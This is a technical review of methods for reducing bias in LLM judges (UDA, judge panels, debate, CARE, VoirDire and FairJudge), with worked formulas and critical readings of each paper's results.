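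### How UDA changes the update

BERT, an older language model, turns the two answers and the judge's own answer into embeddings, lists of 768 numbers that are similar for texts with similar content. UDA then compares the embeddings in pairs: the two answers with each other, and each answer with the judge's own. For every pair it records

- the absolute difference between the two lists, number by number;
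- their product, number by number, scaled by the size of the embeddings;
- three summary figures: the cosine similarity (how closely the lists point in the same direction), the difference in size, and the KL divergence, which measures how far apart the lists are once UDA has converted them into probability distributions.

This gives 4,617 numbers per comparison. A small neural network, shared by all judges and questions, turns them into a value of $K$ and a win probability for each answer, $s_i$ and $s_j$, which add up to 1. The win probability replaces the result in the Elo update:

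$$R_i \leftarrow R_i + K_{ij}\,(s_i - \hat{p}_{ij})$$

Here $R_i$ is the rating of model $i$ and $\hat{p}_{ij}$ is its expected result against model $j$. Suppose the two models have equal ratings and a judge picks an answer very similar to its own. The ordinary rule adds 16 points, while UDA adds 0.8 if the network returns $K = 8$ and $s_i = 0.6$.

The network learns without human ratings. Its target, $G$, is the average of all the judges' ordinary Elo ratings at $K = 32$. With $R^{(b)}$ as the corrected ratings from one judge's batch of comparisons, $\bar{R}$ as their average over batches and $\rho$ as correlation, training minimizes

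$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \sum_b \lVert R^{(b)} - G \rVert^2 + \lambda_2 \lVert \bar{R} - G \rVert^2 + \lambda_3 \sum_b \big(1 - \rho(R^{(b)}, G)\big)$$

The first term pulls every judge's ratings towards the panel's average, the second keeps the corrected average close to the original, and the third rewards each judge for spacing the models' ratings as the panel does. The $\lambda$s are fixed weights.

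### Results on ten judges

Ten models both wrote the answers and judged them: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Qwen-Max, Doubao 1.5 Pro and three versions of GLM-4. Zhang and colleagues trained the network on 450,000 verdicts on answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts, then applied it without retraining to 100 new open-ended prompts with human preference labels. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of a model's ratings across the ten judges, averaged over models.

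| Measure | Ordinary Elo | UDA |
|---|---|---|
| Spread between judges, Arena-Hard | 158.5 | 64.8 |
| Spread between judges, new prompts | 194.0 | 71.0 |
| Judges' ratings of their own answers, relative to the other judges' | −21% to +56% | −15% to +4% |
| Average correlation with human ratings, new prompts | 0.651 | 0.812 |

The fall in spread overstates how much closer the judges came to agreeing, because UDA also compressed all the ratings. Halving every rating's distance from the mean would halve the spread without changing any judge's ranking of the models. In the full ratings that Zhang and colleagues published for the new prompts, the gap between the highest- and lowest-rated models, averaged over judges, shrank from 908 points to 478. Relative to that gap, the spread fell by about 30%, compared with 63% in raw points.

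Two judges account for about four fifths of UDA's gain in correlation with people. Claude 3.5 went from −0.17 to 0.45, and GLM-4-Flash from 0.11 to 0.77. The average correlation of the other eight rose from 0.83 to 0.87, though GPT-4o fell from 0.87 to 0.86. The two poor judges were easy to spot without human labels, because their ratings correlated with the panel average at −0.22 and 0.19, while every other judge's correlation was about 0.9 or higher. Dropping them would have left eight uncorrected judges with an average correlation with people of 0.83, slightly better than UDA achieved with all ten.

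A plain average of the ten judges' uncorrected ratings, which UDA uses as its training target, does better still, correlating with human ratings at 0.89. Averaging the corrected ratings gives about 0.91, a negligible difference with only ten models to rank. UDA could therefore help someone who can run only one judge at a time, but it adds little for anyone who already runs the whole panel.

The new prompts test transfer to other questions but not the paper's claim of transfer to new judges, because the same ten models judged both sets.

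Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of the network without the judge's own answer. The judges' ratings came slightly closer together, with a spread of 65.6, but their correlation with human ratings dropped to 0.510, lower than with no correction. The researchers conclude that the network needs information about the judge's style to avoid a "false consensus". This is plausible, but in the preprint's appendix, the ratings labelled as coming from the reduced version follow the human ratings more closely than those labelled as coming from the full one. This contradicts the paper's summary, though the labels may be swapped.

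In the published UDA algorithm, the network doesn't take the judge's verdict as an input, and $s_i$ replaces the verdict in the update. The judge would then affect the ratings only through its own answer to the question. The reduced version removes that answer, so all ten judges would have identical inputs and should end up with nearly identical ratings. Their ratings still differed by 65.6 points, so either the order of the comparisons matters a great deal or the code uses the verdicts in a way that the paper doesn't describe.

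### Biases that cancel and biases that stay

UDA assumes that the panel's average is closer to the truth than a typical judge. Zhang and colleagues support this with a proof about a simplified version in which each judge moves part of the way towards the average. If judge $k$ overrates a model by $\epsilon_k$ points and the average error is $\bar{\epsilon}$, the new error is

$$\epsilon_k' = w\,\epsilon_k + (1-w)\,\bar{\epsilon}, \qquad 0 \le w \le 1$$

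They prove that the sum of the judges' absolute errors cannot increase. It may stay the same, though, and the average signed error never changes. The table shows two panels of three judges, where each judge moves halfway to its panel's average ($w = 0.5$).

| | Errors before | Errors after | Total size | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges err in different directions | +60, −40, −20 | +30, −20, −10 | 120 → 60 | 0 → 0 |
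| Judges err in the same direction | +60, +40, +20 | +50, +40, +30 | 120 → 120 | +40 → +40 |

The spread between judges halves in both panels, so we can't tell from a fall in spread which kind of panel it came from. Alignment can also make an accurate judge worse. If two judges overrate a model by 60 points and a third has no error, moving the third halfway to the panel's average gives it an error of 20 points.

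UDA is well suited to correcting self-preference because each judge favours different answers. A preference for length or attractive formatting is a greater danger because many judges share it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the consensus would then be a "bias average", which UDA might reinforce.

The UDA paper's data probably contain an error shared by all the judges. People rated Claude 3.5's answers at 664, the lowest of the ten models. All ten judges rated them much higher, at 1,089 on average, and after UDA the average was 1,109. The judges' ratings alone could not have exposed this error, because all ten differed from the human rating in the same direction.

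### How many votes is a panel worth?

Voting also improves a panel's accuracy only if the judges err on different items. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 78% of the time. If they always err on the same items, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single judge.

Panels became popular after *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with a jury of three smaller models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On three sets of factual questions, where the judges decided whether an answer matched a reference, the jury's kappa with human graders was 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867, against 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830 for GPT-4. The jury cost less than a seventh as much. It also reduced self-preference. GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second on a chatbot leaderboard, while human votes put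 that version fourth, and the jury's rankings were closer to the human ones.

However, GPT-4 was an unusually weak baseline here. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on the first set from 0.627 to 0.725. The jury's kappa was only 0.014 and 0.004 higher than its best member's on two sets, and 0.006 lower on the third.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a larger panel contains. Nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label served as the correct answer. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, the number of effective votes is

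$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be only as informative as $1/0.391 \approx 2.6$ independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

The panel was right on 72.0% of items and Qwen3-32B alone on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two related datasets, the best single judge beat the panel, 84.2% to 77.7% and 91.2% to 88.7%. Identifying that judge requires correct answers, so someone without labels may still prefer a panel to reduce the risk of choosing a poor judge. Established methods that weight judges' votes by their estimated reliability closed at most 11% of the gap between the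 panel and independent judges.

These items test classification, but Kohli also found about two effective votes on RewardBench, where the judges compare answers. Voting adds little in other pairwise tests too. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tests judges against human preferences about advertising in chatbot replies. In its two settings, a majority vote of eight models matched people on 47.9% and 50.4% of items, compared with 48.1% and 50.3% for the best single judges. Asking the same model repeatedly also improves accuracy only a little. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports accuracy of 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2% for one, three and five votes from a small Qwen model.

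Adding a judge can still remove some bias. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) averaged judges' scores for sentiment and toxicity and found that bias fell with each added judge, up to five. The second judge reduced it the most. Groups that also varied the prompt or the rating scale did better than groups that varied only the model, presumably because their judges' errors overlapped less.

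*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) suggests using a few known correct answers to compare how often judges agree with one another and how often they are correct. Its judges predicted which of two designs had won in real user tests. They agreed with one another much more often than with the test results, so their consensus was poor evidence that a prediction was correct.

### Does debate help?

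Judges that vote don't see one another's reasons, whereas judges that debate can respond to them, which could expose a bad argument or spread it. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a debate between a judge and a critic. The judge scores both answers and explains its scores. The critic, whose prompt encourages it to disagree, criticizes the verdict and gives its own. The judge then keeps or changes its scores, and its latest verdict after three rounds is the final one.

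The researchers ran each debate with and without a change that should not affect the verdict: swapping the answers, padding one of them, adding a claim about majority opinion, or asking the judge to reason first. They recorded how often the final verdict stayed the same. Nine pairings of judge and critic, four changes and two datasets gave 72 comparisons. Consistency fell after the first round in all 72, and by the third round it had returned to its original level in only two.

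The table shows swap consistency on MT-Bench. PINE modifies a model internally so that the order of the answers can't affect it. The researchers applied PINE to a Qwen model that served as the critic.

| Judge | Critic | No debate | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Itself | 82.1% | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Itself | 79.3% | 66.7% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Itself | 81.4% | 77.3% | 72.7% |
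| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen with PINE | 79.3% | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen with PINE | 81.4% | 80.2% | 82.1% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but their results also fit another explanation. A critic told to disagree will flip some close verdicts, and it may flip different ones when the same debate is run twice. That would lower consistency on every test even if bias had not increased. Repeating each debate on identical input, the baseline that CALM uses for single judges, would distinguish the two explanations. The PINE critic shows that debate need not make verdicts less stable, but its benefit was uneven. On the second dataset, Llama ended at 78.8%, below the 82.3% it achieved alone.

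Ma and colleagues also tested a "meta-judge", which reads several judges' verdicts and either picks one or writes its own. This was safer than debate, as overall consistency stayed within about two points of a single judge's, and larger pools sometimes reduced position bias. When GPT-4o-mini wrote its own verdict after reading four others, its swap consistency on the second dataset rose from 79.3% to 85.4%, but its resistance to padded answers fell slightly, from 78.9% to 76.8%. This is possibly because judges often favour different positions but tend to share a bias towards longer answers.

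### Separating quality from a shared bias

Voting and averaging count any bias the judges share as quality. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) instead assume that judges' scores reflect both quality and a few hidden confounders, such as length or style, that affect many judges at once. Their method, CARE (Confounder-Aware Aggregation for Reliable Evaluation), uses the pattern of scores to try to separate quality from these confounders.

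It starts from the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores. This shows how closely two judges' scores move together after allowing for all the others. CARE splits the matrix into two parts:

$$\Theta = S - L$$

$S$ has few non-zero entries and captures direct links between particular judges, such as two versions of the same model. $L$ captures a few hidden factors that affect many judges, and its eigenvectors show how strongly each judge responds to each factor. CARE treats the strongest factor as quality and the rest as confounders, then weights the judges by their response to the quality factor. A second version, for yes-or-no labels and preferences, divides the judges into three groups that are independent once the hidden factors are known. It then recovers those factors from the joint pattern across the groups.

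Zhao, Shin and colleagues tested panels of 11 to 20 open models on 12 datasets. CARE had the lowest error on all six scoring tasks. The headline 26.8% reduction in error is relative to majority voting on UltraFeedback, a set of rated chatbot answers. CARE's error there was 9% lower than that of a plain average, which itself did much better than voting. On a set of peer reviews, one of the confounders CARE found had a correlation of 0.49 with review length, so CARE can detect a recognizable bias that nobody specified in advance.

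CARE's weak point is that it assumes the strongest factor the judges share is quality. If length sways the judges more than quality does, it will score length instead. If every judge weighs quality and length in the same proportion, CARE can't separate the two, because they affect the scores in the same pattern across judges. Zhao, Shin and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the quality factor when that assumption is in doubt.

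Two of CARE's creators later proved that scores alone cannot settle the matter. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, write the judges' scores as

$$x = uq + vc$$

where $q$ is quality, $c$ is a shared nuisance such as length, and $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular lists of the judges' responses to each. If $q$ and $c$ are independent and follow the same bell curve, exchanging the labels "quality" and "length" leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. No amount of scoring can reveal which is which, just as Xu and colleagues found for a single judge's comparisons.

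Shin and Sala's solution, VoirDire, has the same judges score some answers before and after a change in formatting, length or position that should not affect their quality. Subtracting one set of scores from the other cancels $q$, leaving the judges' response to the change, plus noise. VoirDire reduces the parts of the scores that respond most to such changes and gives less weight to judges whose scores change most. The table compares it with older methods on four sets of human or benchmark preferences, using the same 20 small open models as judges. The CARE column gives the better of its two versions.

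| Dataset | Majority vote | Average score | CARE | VoirDire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 55.1% | 59.6% | 64.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 57.7% | 59.6% | 60.5% | 65.8% |
| HelpSteer3 | 49.0% | 51.7% | 59.2% | 61.0% |
| MT-Bench | 60.0% | 61.3% | 59.4% | 62.4% |

On MT-Bench, CARE did worse than a plain average, as one would expect if its strongest factor partly reflected something other than quality. VoirDire did best on all four benchmarks, although it beat averaging by only 1.1 points on MT-Bench. None of the judges had more than 14 billion parameters, and on Chatbot Arena their average score was barely better than chance. Stronger judges would leave less room for improvement.

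VoirDire needs no labels to create the rewrites, but Shin and Sala used a labeled validation set to choose which kinds of rewrite to include and how strongly to correct. The method also depends on the rewrites leaving quality unchanged. If a longer version of an answer is more helpful, VoirDire will treat the judges' preference for it as bias and over-correct.

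## How does FairJudge train a judge, and what do its results show?

UDA and CARE correct the output of existing judges, while FairJudge changes the judge itself. Yang, Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters that reads text and images, to follow grading criteria, ignore irrelevant cues, and score answers in line with its pairwise verdicts. They released a preprint in February 2026 and presented the work at ICML, a machine-learning conference, later that year. The trained judge agrees with people more often than the original model. It is much less clear that the training reduced bias, because the preprint never directly measures how an irrelevant cue affects the judge's verdicts.

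### Criteria and mode as part of the input

Yang and colleagues describe the usual LLM judge as a fixed function whose criteria are hidden in the model's weights or in a prompt written for one evaluation mode, such as pointwise or pairwise. They replace it with the policy $\pi(y \mid x, c, m)$, in which the verdict $y$ depends on the material $x$, the criteria $c$ and the mode $m$. The verdict should change when a change in the rubric warrants it but not when the answers swap places, and pointwise scores should rank the answers in the same order as the pairwise verdict.

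FairJudge differs from other judges in its training, which uses examples chosen to teach these properties. The formula also fits any other language model with a rubric in its prompt.

### Training examples based on GPT-4's verdicts

The training set, FairJudge-16K, comes from data that *JudgeLM* introduced in 2023. That data contains 100,000 questions, each with a pair of answers, mostly from open models such as LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna. GPT-4 scored both answers and explained its scores, for about $4,000 in total. The original labels are therefore based on GPT-4's assessments of answers from 2023, not on human preferences.

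Yang and colleagues grouped the questions by topic and used GPT-4's scores to label each pair's winner and difficulty. They then sampled about 7,900 records across the combinations of topic, difficulty and winner. This removed the pairs in which both answers were bad (10.8% of the original data), raised the share of hard pairs from 6.1% to 16.8%, and lowered the share of easy pairs from 55.9% to 38.9%. The preprint does not explain how 7,900 records became 16,000 examples, though using each record in both pointwise and pairwise form would give roughly that number.

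A judge can learn finer distinctions from hard pairs, but their labels are probably less reliable. If pairs are hard because their scores are close, they are the kind on which the order of the answers affected GPT-4's judgments most in the 2023 tests.

Each record in the new dataset has a task, reference information, the answers, a rubric, written reasoning and a final verdict. The rubric is usually part of the input, but in some examples the model has to write it. To teach the judge to ignore irrelevant cues, FairJudge also creates versions that differ in answer order, length, formatting, reasoning style or source model. Other examples present the same content in pointwise and pairwise form.

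Swapping the answers along with their labels effectively breaks the link between position and winning. Even if GPT-4 favoured the first answer, the student trains on examples in which the same answer wins from both positions. Swapping doesn't remove a length bias, because if GPT-4 overrated long answers, the longer answer still wins in both versions. Removing that bias requires examples in which the length changes, the quality stays the same, and the label is correct. Yang and colleagues describe such examples in general terms but do not report how many there are for each cue or how they checked that quality was unchanged.

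### Learning to judge, then learning from comparisons

Training has three stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example judgments word by word. This teaches it to read the rubric, reason about the answers and give a verdict in a machine-readable format. But the examples are all good judgments, so the model doesn't learn which mistakes to avoid.

The second stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), shows the model two judgments of the same item and makes one more likely relative to the other. Call the item $q$, the preferred judgment $y^+$ and the rejected one $y^-$. A frozen reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, serves as the starting point for measuring change. The loss is

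$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid q)}\right]\right)\right]$$

The two fractions show how much more or less likely each judgment has become since training began. At the start both are 1, so the difference between their logs is 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred judgment and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta = 1$, the sigmoid becomes $\sigma(\log 4) = 0.8$ and the loss falls to 0.22. With a smaller $\beta$, the probabilities must change more to reduce the loss by the same amount.

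DPO was already an established way to train judges. *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, by Wang, Xu and colleagues, used 680,000 training examples, and *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* combined supervised fine-tuning with DPO. Yang and colleagues' contribution is to use DPO to reduce bias. In the main text, they describe the preferred judgment as following the rubric and ignoring irrelevant changes, and the rejected judgment as showing systematic bias.

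The appendix defines the pairs differently, taking the preferred judgment from a stronger teacher judge and the rejected one from the current model or a weaker judge. The two descriptions match only if the teacher is unbiased and the other judge was misled by a cue. If the other judge lacked knowledge instead, DPO corrects an error rather than a bias. The teacher may also be biased. If both judges choose a padded wrong answer and the teacher explains its choice more fluently, DPO would make the teacher's biased judgment more likely. A filter that kept only unbiased teacher judgments would prevent this, but the appendix describes no such filter and doesn't name the teacher.

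### Rewards relative to a group

In the third stage, the model writes several judgments of the same item and learns from its own attempts. The method, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), suits judging because a program can easily check a short verdict or a score. The judge can also develop its own reasoning, since the reward depends only on the result. For judgments $j = 1, \dots, M$ with rewards $r_j$, GRPO calculates each one's advantage over the group:

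$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\mu_r$ is the mean reward and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation. Suppose the reference scores for two answers are 8 and 6, so the first should win. The judge writes four judgments, with the verdicts A, B, A, B. A correct verdict earns 2 and a wrong one 0:

| Judgment | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | +1 |
| 2 | B | 0 | −1 |
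| 3 | A | 2 | +1 |
| 4 | B | 0 | −1 |

The mean and standard deviation are both 1. Training makes the first and third judgments more likely and the others less likely. With rewards of 2, 2, 2 and 0, the three correct judgments would each have an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so GRPO gives the most weight to the unusual result.

The full objective limits how far each update can go. Writing $\varrho_j$ for the probability of a judgment under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference, GRPO maximises

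$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\min\left(\varrho_j A_j,\ \text{clip}(\varrho_j, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_j\right) - \lambda D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

averaged over items. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the model gains nothing extra from making a good judgment more than 20% more likely. The last term penalises drifting away from the reference model.

### What the consistency reward compares

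Yang and colleagues designed the third stage to make a judge's scores agree with its pairwise verdicts. In the main text, they describe sampling judgments of an item in different modes and rewarding groups that don't contradict each other. The formula in the appendix has no such comparison. It gives each judgment a reward by comparing it with a reference:

| What the judge returns | Reward |
|---|---|
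| A full pairwise judgment with reasoning | 2 if the winner matches the order of the two reference scores, otherwise 0 |
| A score alone | 2 minus the distance from the reference score, but never below 0 |
| A pairwise verdict alone | 2 if it matches the reference verdict exactly, otherwise 0 |

A judgment that the program can't read earns 0. The last two rows cover training for a fast mode, in which the judge leaves out its reasoning. This training encourages fast scores to match full scores and fast pairwise verdicts to match full ones, which is different from making scores agree with pairwise verdicts.

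The rule rewards agreement with the references and doesn't penalise a judge for contradicting itself. In the example with reference scores of 8 and 6, a judge that scores both answers 7 earns 1 for each score and 2 for choosing A in the pairwise comparison, even though equal scores imply a tie. A judge that scores the answers 6 and 8 and then chooses B is consistent, but it earns 0 for each of the three judgments.

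This may still improve consistency indirectly, since a judge that matched the references in both modes could not contradict itself. It also gives little reward to a judge that calls everything a tie. But the judge can also learn the references' errors. If GPT-4 scored the longer answer higher than it deserved, GRPO rewards FairJudge for doing the same.

GRPO's group calculation also can't correct position bias if the judge always picks the first answer. All four judgments then earn 2 when the better answer comes first and 0 when it comes second. Rewards don't vary within either group, so every advantage is zero. FairJudge has to rely on the earlier stages to remove this bias, or at least weaken it enough that the judge sometimes picks the other answer.

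Two other methods avoid this by calculating advantages over both orders together. In the example, the eight rewards have a mean of 1, so the judge's choice has an advantage of +1 in one order and −1 in the other. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, developed one of these methods after finding that judges trained with reinforcement learning still changed their verdicts when the order changed, more often on harder questions. They interpret this as guessing. Their method adds the shared advantage to the ordinary one for each order, because the shared one alone could hurt performance. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge beat GPT-4o by 6.7% on tests of judging reasoning.

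Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, also compare the judge's own verdicts. Each verdict earns +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. Both verdicts in a swapped pair then earn an extra $\lambda$ if they pick the same answer, or lose $\lambda$ if they don't. Leaving out small rewards for length and format, the totals for a pair of verdicts are:

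| Verdicts in the two orders | Total reward | Total if $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | $2 + 2\lambda$ | 4 |
| One right, one wrong | $-2\lambda$ | −2 |
| Both wrong | $-2 + 2\lambda$ | 0 |

If $\lambda$ is above 0.5, a judge earns more for being wrong in both orders than for being right in only one. Zheng and colleagues report less order bias with strong overall performance, so the accuracy reward seems to limit this problem. Still, the formula shows why a reward for consistency needs to be paired with a test of accuracy. GPT-4o with the bias detector had the same problem when many of its order-dependent verdicts became consistently wrong.

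### Results against the original model

The table compares FairJudge-8B with Qwen3-VL-8B, the model it started from. Most rows show agreement with the test set's labels. The multimodal test measures accuracy on tasks that include images, and the last row measures cross-mode consistency.

| Test | Source of the labels | Qwen3-VL-8B | FairJudge-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | People | 69.63% | 76.83% |
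| Multimodal tasks | People | 67.23% | 69.52% |
| RewardBench | RewardBench's own preference labels | 82.08% | 84.79% |
| JudgeLM | GPT-4, with checks by JudgeLM's creators | 73.84% | 78.82% |
| FairJudge-Benchmark-1K | The same records and pipeline as the training data | 66.35% | 71.50% |
| Cross-mode consistency, FairJudge-Benchmark-1K | None needed | 60.59% | 65.52% |

The PandaLM result is the best evidence that training made the judge agree with people more often. The gain of 7.2 points is about 70 more correct verdicts in a set of roughly 1,000 pairs, too many to be explained by chance. Many of the questions also differ in type from the training data. According to *JudgeLM*, 49% of them belong to categories absent from its own test set, such as business, summarising and factual questions. That test set has the same categories as JudgeLM's training data.

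The test is fairly easy by current standards, though. *PandaLM* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used answers from five models of about 7 billion parameters, including LLaMA-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Three trained annotators labelled each pair of answers, and the researchers cut the set from 2,500 pairs to 1,000 by removing those on which the annotators strongly disagreed. The annotators' average kappas on the remaining pairs were 0.85 to 0.88, or roughly nine matching verdicts in ten. FairJudge could therefore still improve on these pairs, and its score doesn't show how well it would judge two strong answers from 2026.

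The multimodal gain is smaller and less consistent. FairJudge did better than the original model on six of ten tasks, worse on three and the same on one. The percentages imply that most tasks have fewer than 100 items. On pictures generated from text prompts, for example, a rise from 53.06% to 61.22% corresponds to a rise from 26 to 30 correct verdicts out of 49. Across all ten tasks, FairJudge gave about 11 more correct verdicts out of nearly 770. This supports the more modest claim that training on text did not damage its ability to judge images.

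Training raised FairJudge's cross-mode consistency by 4.9 points, but it still contradicted itself on more than a third of items. Its base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 60.59% before this training, while Qwen2.5-72B, a model nine times larger, scored 53.76%. More than half of FairJudge's lead over the larger model therefore existed before training. TrustJudge, a method from Wang, Song and colleagues that requires no training, cut contradictions by 8.4 points in Llama 3.1 70B. The two results come from different data and models, but they suggest that a user should try TrustJudge before training a judge.

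### Where FairJudge doesn't lead

Larger or older judges sometimes match or beat FairJudge. On the JudgeLM test, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with the labels on 79.59% of pairs, slightly more than FairJudge's 78.82%. On multimodal tasks, FairJudge had the best score in only two categories and tied for best in another. Flex-Judge, another trained judge, had the best score in four, though its average was about one point lower than FairJudge's.

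FairJudge also did not improve steadily with size:

| Test | FairJudge-2B | FairJudge-4B | FairJudge-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | 71.53% | 69.31% | 76.83% |
| JudgeLM | 71.20% | 75.07% | 78.82% |
| FairJudge-Benchmark-1K | 62.17% | 67.74% | 71.50% |

Each larger model did better on the two tests based on JudgeLM's records, but on PandaLM, the one test with human labels, agreement fell by 2.2 points between the 2B and 4B models. Yang and colleagues nevertheless describe the improvements across sizes as stable and monotonic. The 4B model may have learned GPT-4's preferences better without getting closer to people's. The fall could also be chance, since it involves only about 22 pairs. The preprint gives no scores for the untrained 2B and 4B models, so we can't tell how much either gained from training.

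The comparisons with older judges may be unreliable, because *FairJudge* reports lower scores for JudgeLM-7B than *JudgeLM* does. On the JudgeLM test, *FairJudge* gives JudgeLM-7B 78.00%, just below FairJudge-8B. *JudgeLM* reported 81.11% for the same judge without reference answers and 84.08% with them, so if the tests are equivalent, the older judge is ahead. The difference is much larger on RewardBench, where *FairJudge* reports 46.57% for JudgeLM-7B, worse than random guessing between two answers, and *JudgeLM* reports 78.5%. This 32-point gap more plausibly comes from a prompt or output format that didn't suit JudgeLM than from a difference in how the two papers calculate the overall score, which is unlikely to have so large an effect.

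Yang and colleagues also left out JudgeLM's larger versions. Its 33B model scored 75.18% on PandaLM in the earlier tests, only 1.7 points below FairJudge-8B. FairJudge-8B is about a quarter of the size, so nearly equal performance would still be useful. But the small gap weakens the claim that FairJudge's training method is far better than earlier ones, especially as FairJudge started from a much newer model.

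### Which labels measure agreement with people?

FairJudge's agreement score on the JudgeLM test may partly reflect its training on GPT-4's scores. JudgeLM's creators checked the 5,000 test items by hand and gave their own verdicts before seeing GPT-4's, but the caption of their main results table gives GPT-4's annotations as the correct answers. Yang and colleagues don't specify which labels they used to test FairJudge. If they used GPT-4's, FairJudge has an advantage, including on items where GPT-4 was biased.

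FairJudge-Benchmark-1K is even closer to the training data, because Yang and colleagues took it from the same processed records, though they kept its items out of training. People checked the records' format and looked for leaks between the training and benchmark sets, but did not relabel the answers or change the verdicts. The benchmark can show whether FairJudge learned its task, but any biased verdict in the original records would count as correct in both training and testing.

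GPT-4 had such biases. In *JudgeLM*'s test, swapping the order of the answers changed GPT-4's verdict on 14.2% of pairs, with 6.1% shifting towards the first answer and 8.1% towards the second. These shifts nearly cancel out, so much of the change was probably instability on close pairs. But the AlpacaEval tests showed that GPT-4 also favoured longer and more detailed answers, and a student that agrees with it more closely may learn that preference.

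PandaLM and the multimodal tasks are therefore the clearest tests of agreement with humans. RewardBench is also useful because its labels come from outside FairJudge's pipeline, but FairJudge gains 2.7 points there, less than on PandaLM.

### Does any result show less bias?

The preprint's results tables don't show how often FairJudge changes its verdict when the answers are swapped or when one is padded or reformatted. Yang and colleagues include an example in which a baseline model prefers an answer with generic, irrelevant advice, while FairJudge chooses the one that addresses the question. This single example doesn't show how often FairJudge resists such padding.

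FairJudge's ablation study, which leaves out one training stage at a time, is the closest thing to a test. The table shows agreement with the labels.

| Version | PandaLM | JudgeLM | FairJudge-Benchmark-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.63% | 73.84% | 66.35% |
| Without supervised fine-tuning | 74.07% | 76.32% | 68.62% |
| Without DPO | 75.70% | 77.58% | 68.15% |
| Without GRPO | 74.50% | 76.78% | 68.85% |
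| All three stages | 76.83% | 78.82% | 71.50% |

Removing DPO, the stage meant to reduce bias, lowers agreement by 1.1 points on PandaLM, 1.2 on JudgeLM and 3.4 on FairJudge's own benchmark. The drop is smallest on PandaLM, the test with human labels, and largest on FairJudge's benchmark, which is most like the training data. On PandaLM, supervised fine-tuning and GRPO together account for 6.1 points of the 7.2-point total gain.

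Even a larger drop would not show that DPO had reduced bias, because this stage trains the model on additional judgments from a stronger teacher. Those judgments could make it better at detecting factual errors without changing its bias toward long answers. A better control would keep the DPO stage but remove the examples with altered length, order and formatting. Zhou and colleagues tested their own training method with this kind of control, comparing judges trained with and without bias-augmented examples.

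Small differences in these tables are hard to trust because the preprint reports two different sets of results for the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B. Its agreement is 69.63% in one table and 70.05% in another on PandaLM, 73.84% and 72.15% on JudgeLM, and 66.35% and 63.93% on FairJudge-Benchmark-1K. The 1.7-point gap on JudgeLM is larger than the effect of removing DPO there. On PandaLM, the model's macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to wins for A, wins for B and ties, is 54.05 in one table and 63.79 in the other. FairJudge scores 72.18, so its apparent gain is about 18 or 8 points, depending on the table.

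Yang and colleagues conclude from their ablation that removing GRPO hurts performance most, but in their table, removing supervised fine-tuning causes the largest fall in macro-F1 on all three tests and the largest fall in agreement on two. On FairJudge-Benchmark-1K, the model without supervised fine-tuning also has the same four scores, to two decimal places, as a differently labelled setting in the appendix. Either the two labels describe the same model or one row is a mistake.

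That appendix table compares two settings, "speed" and "speed_res", without explaining the names. FairJudge's main results come from "speed". With "speed_res", the judge's verdicts matched people's on 73.54% of PandaLM pairs, which would reduce the gain over the original model from 7.2 points to 3.9. If "speed" means the fast mode without reasoning, the main results may not apply to a user who wants the judge to explain its verdicts.

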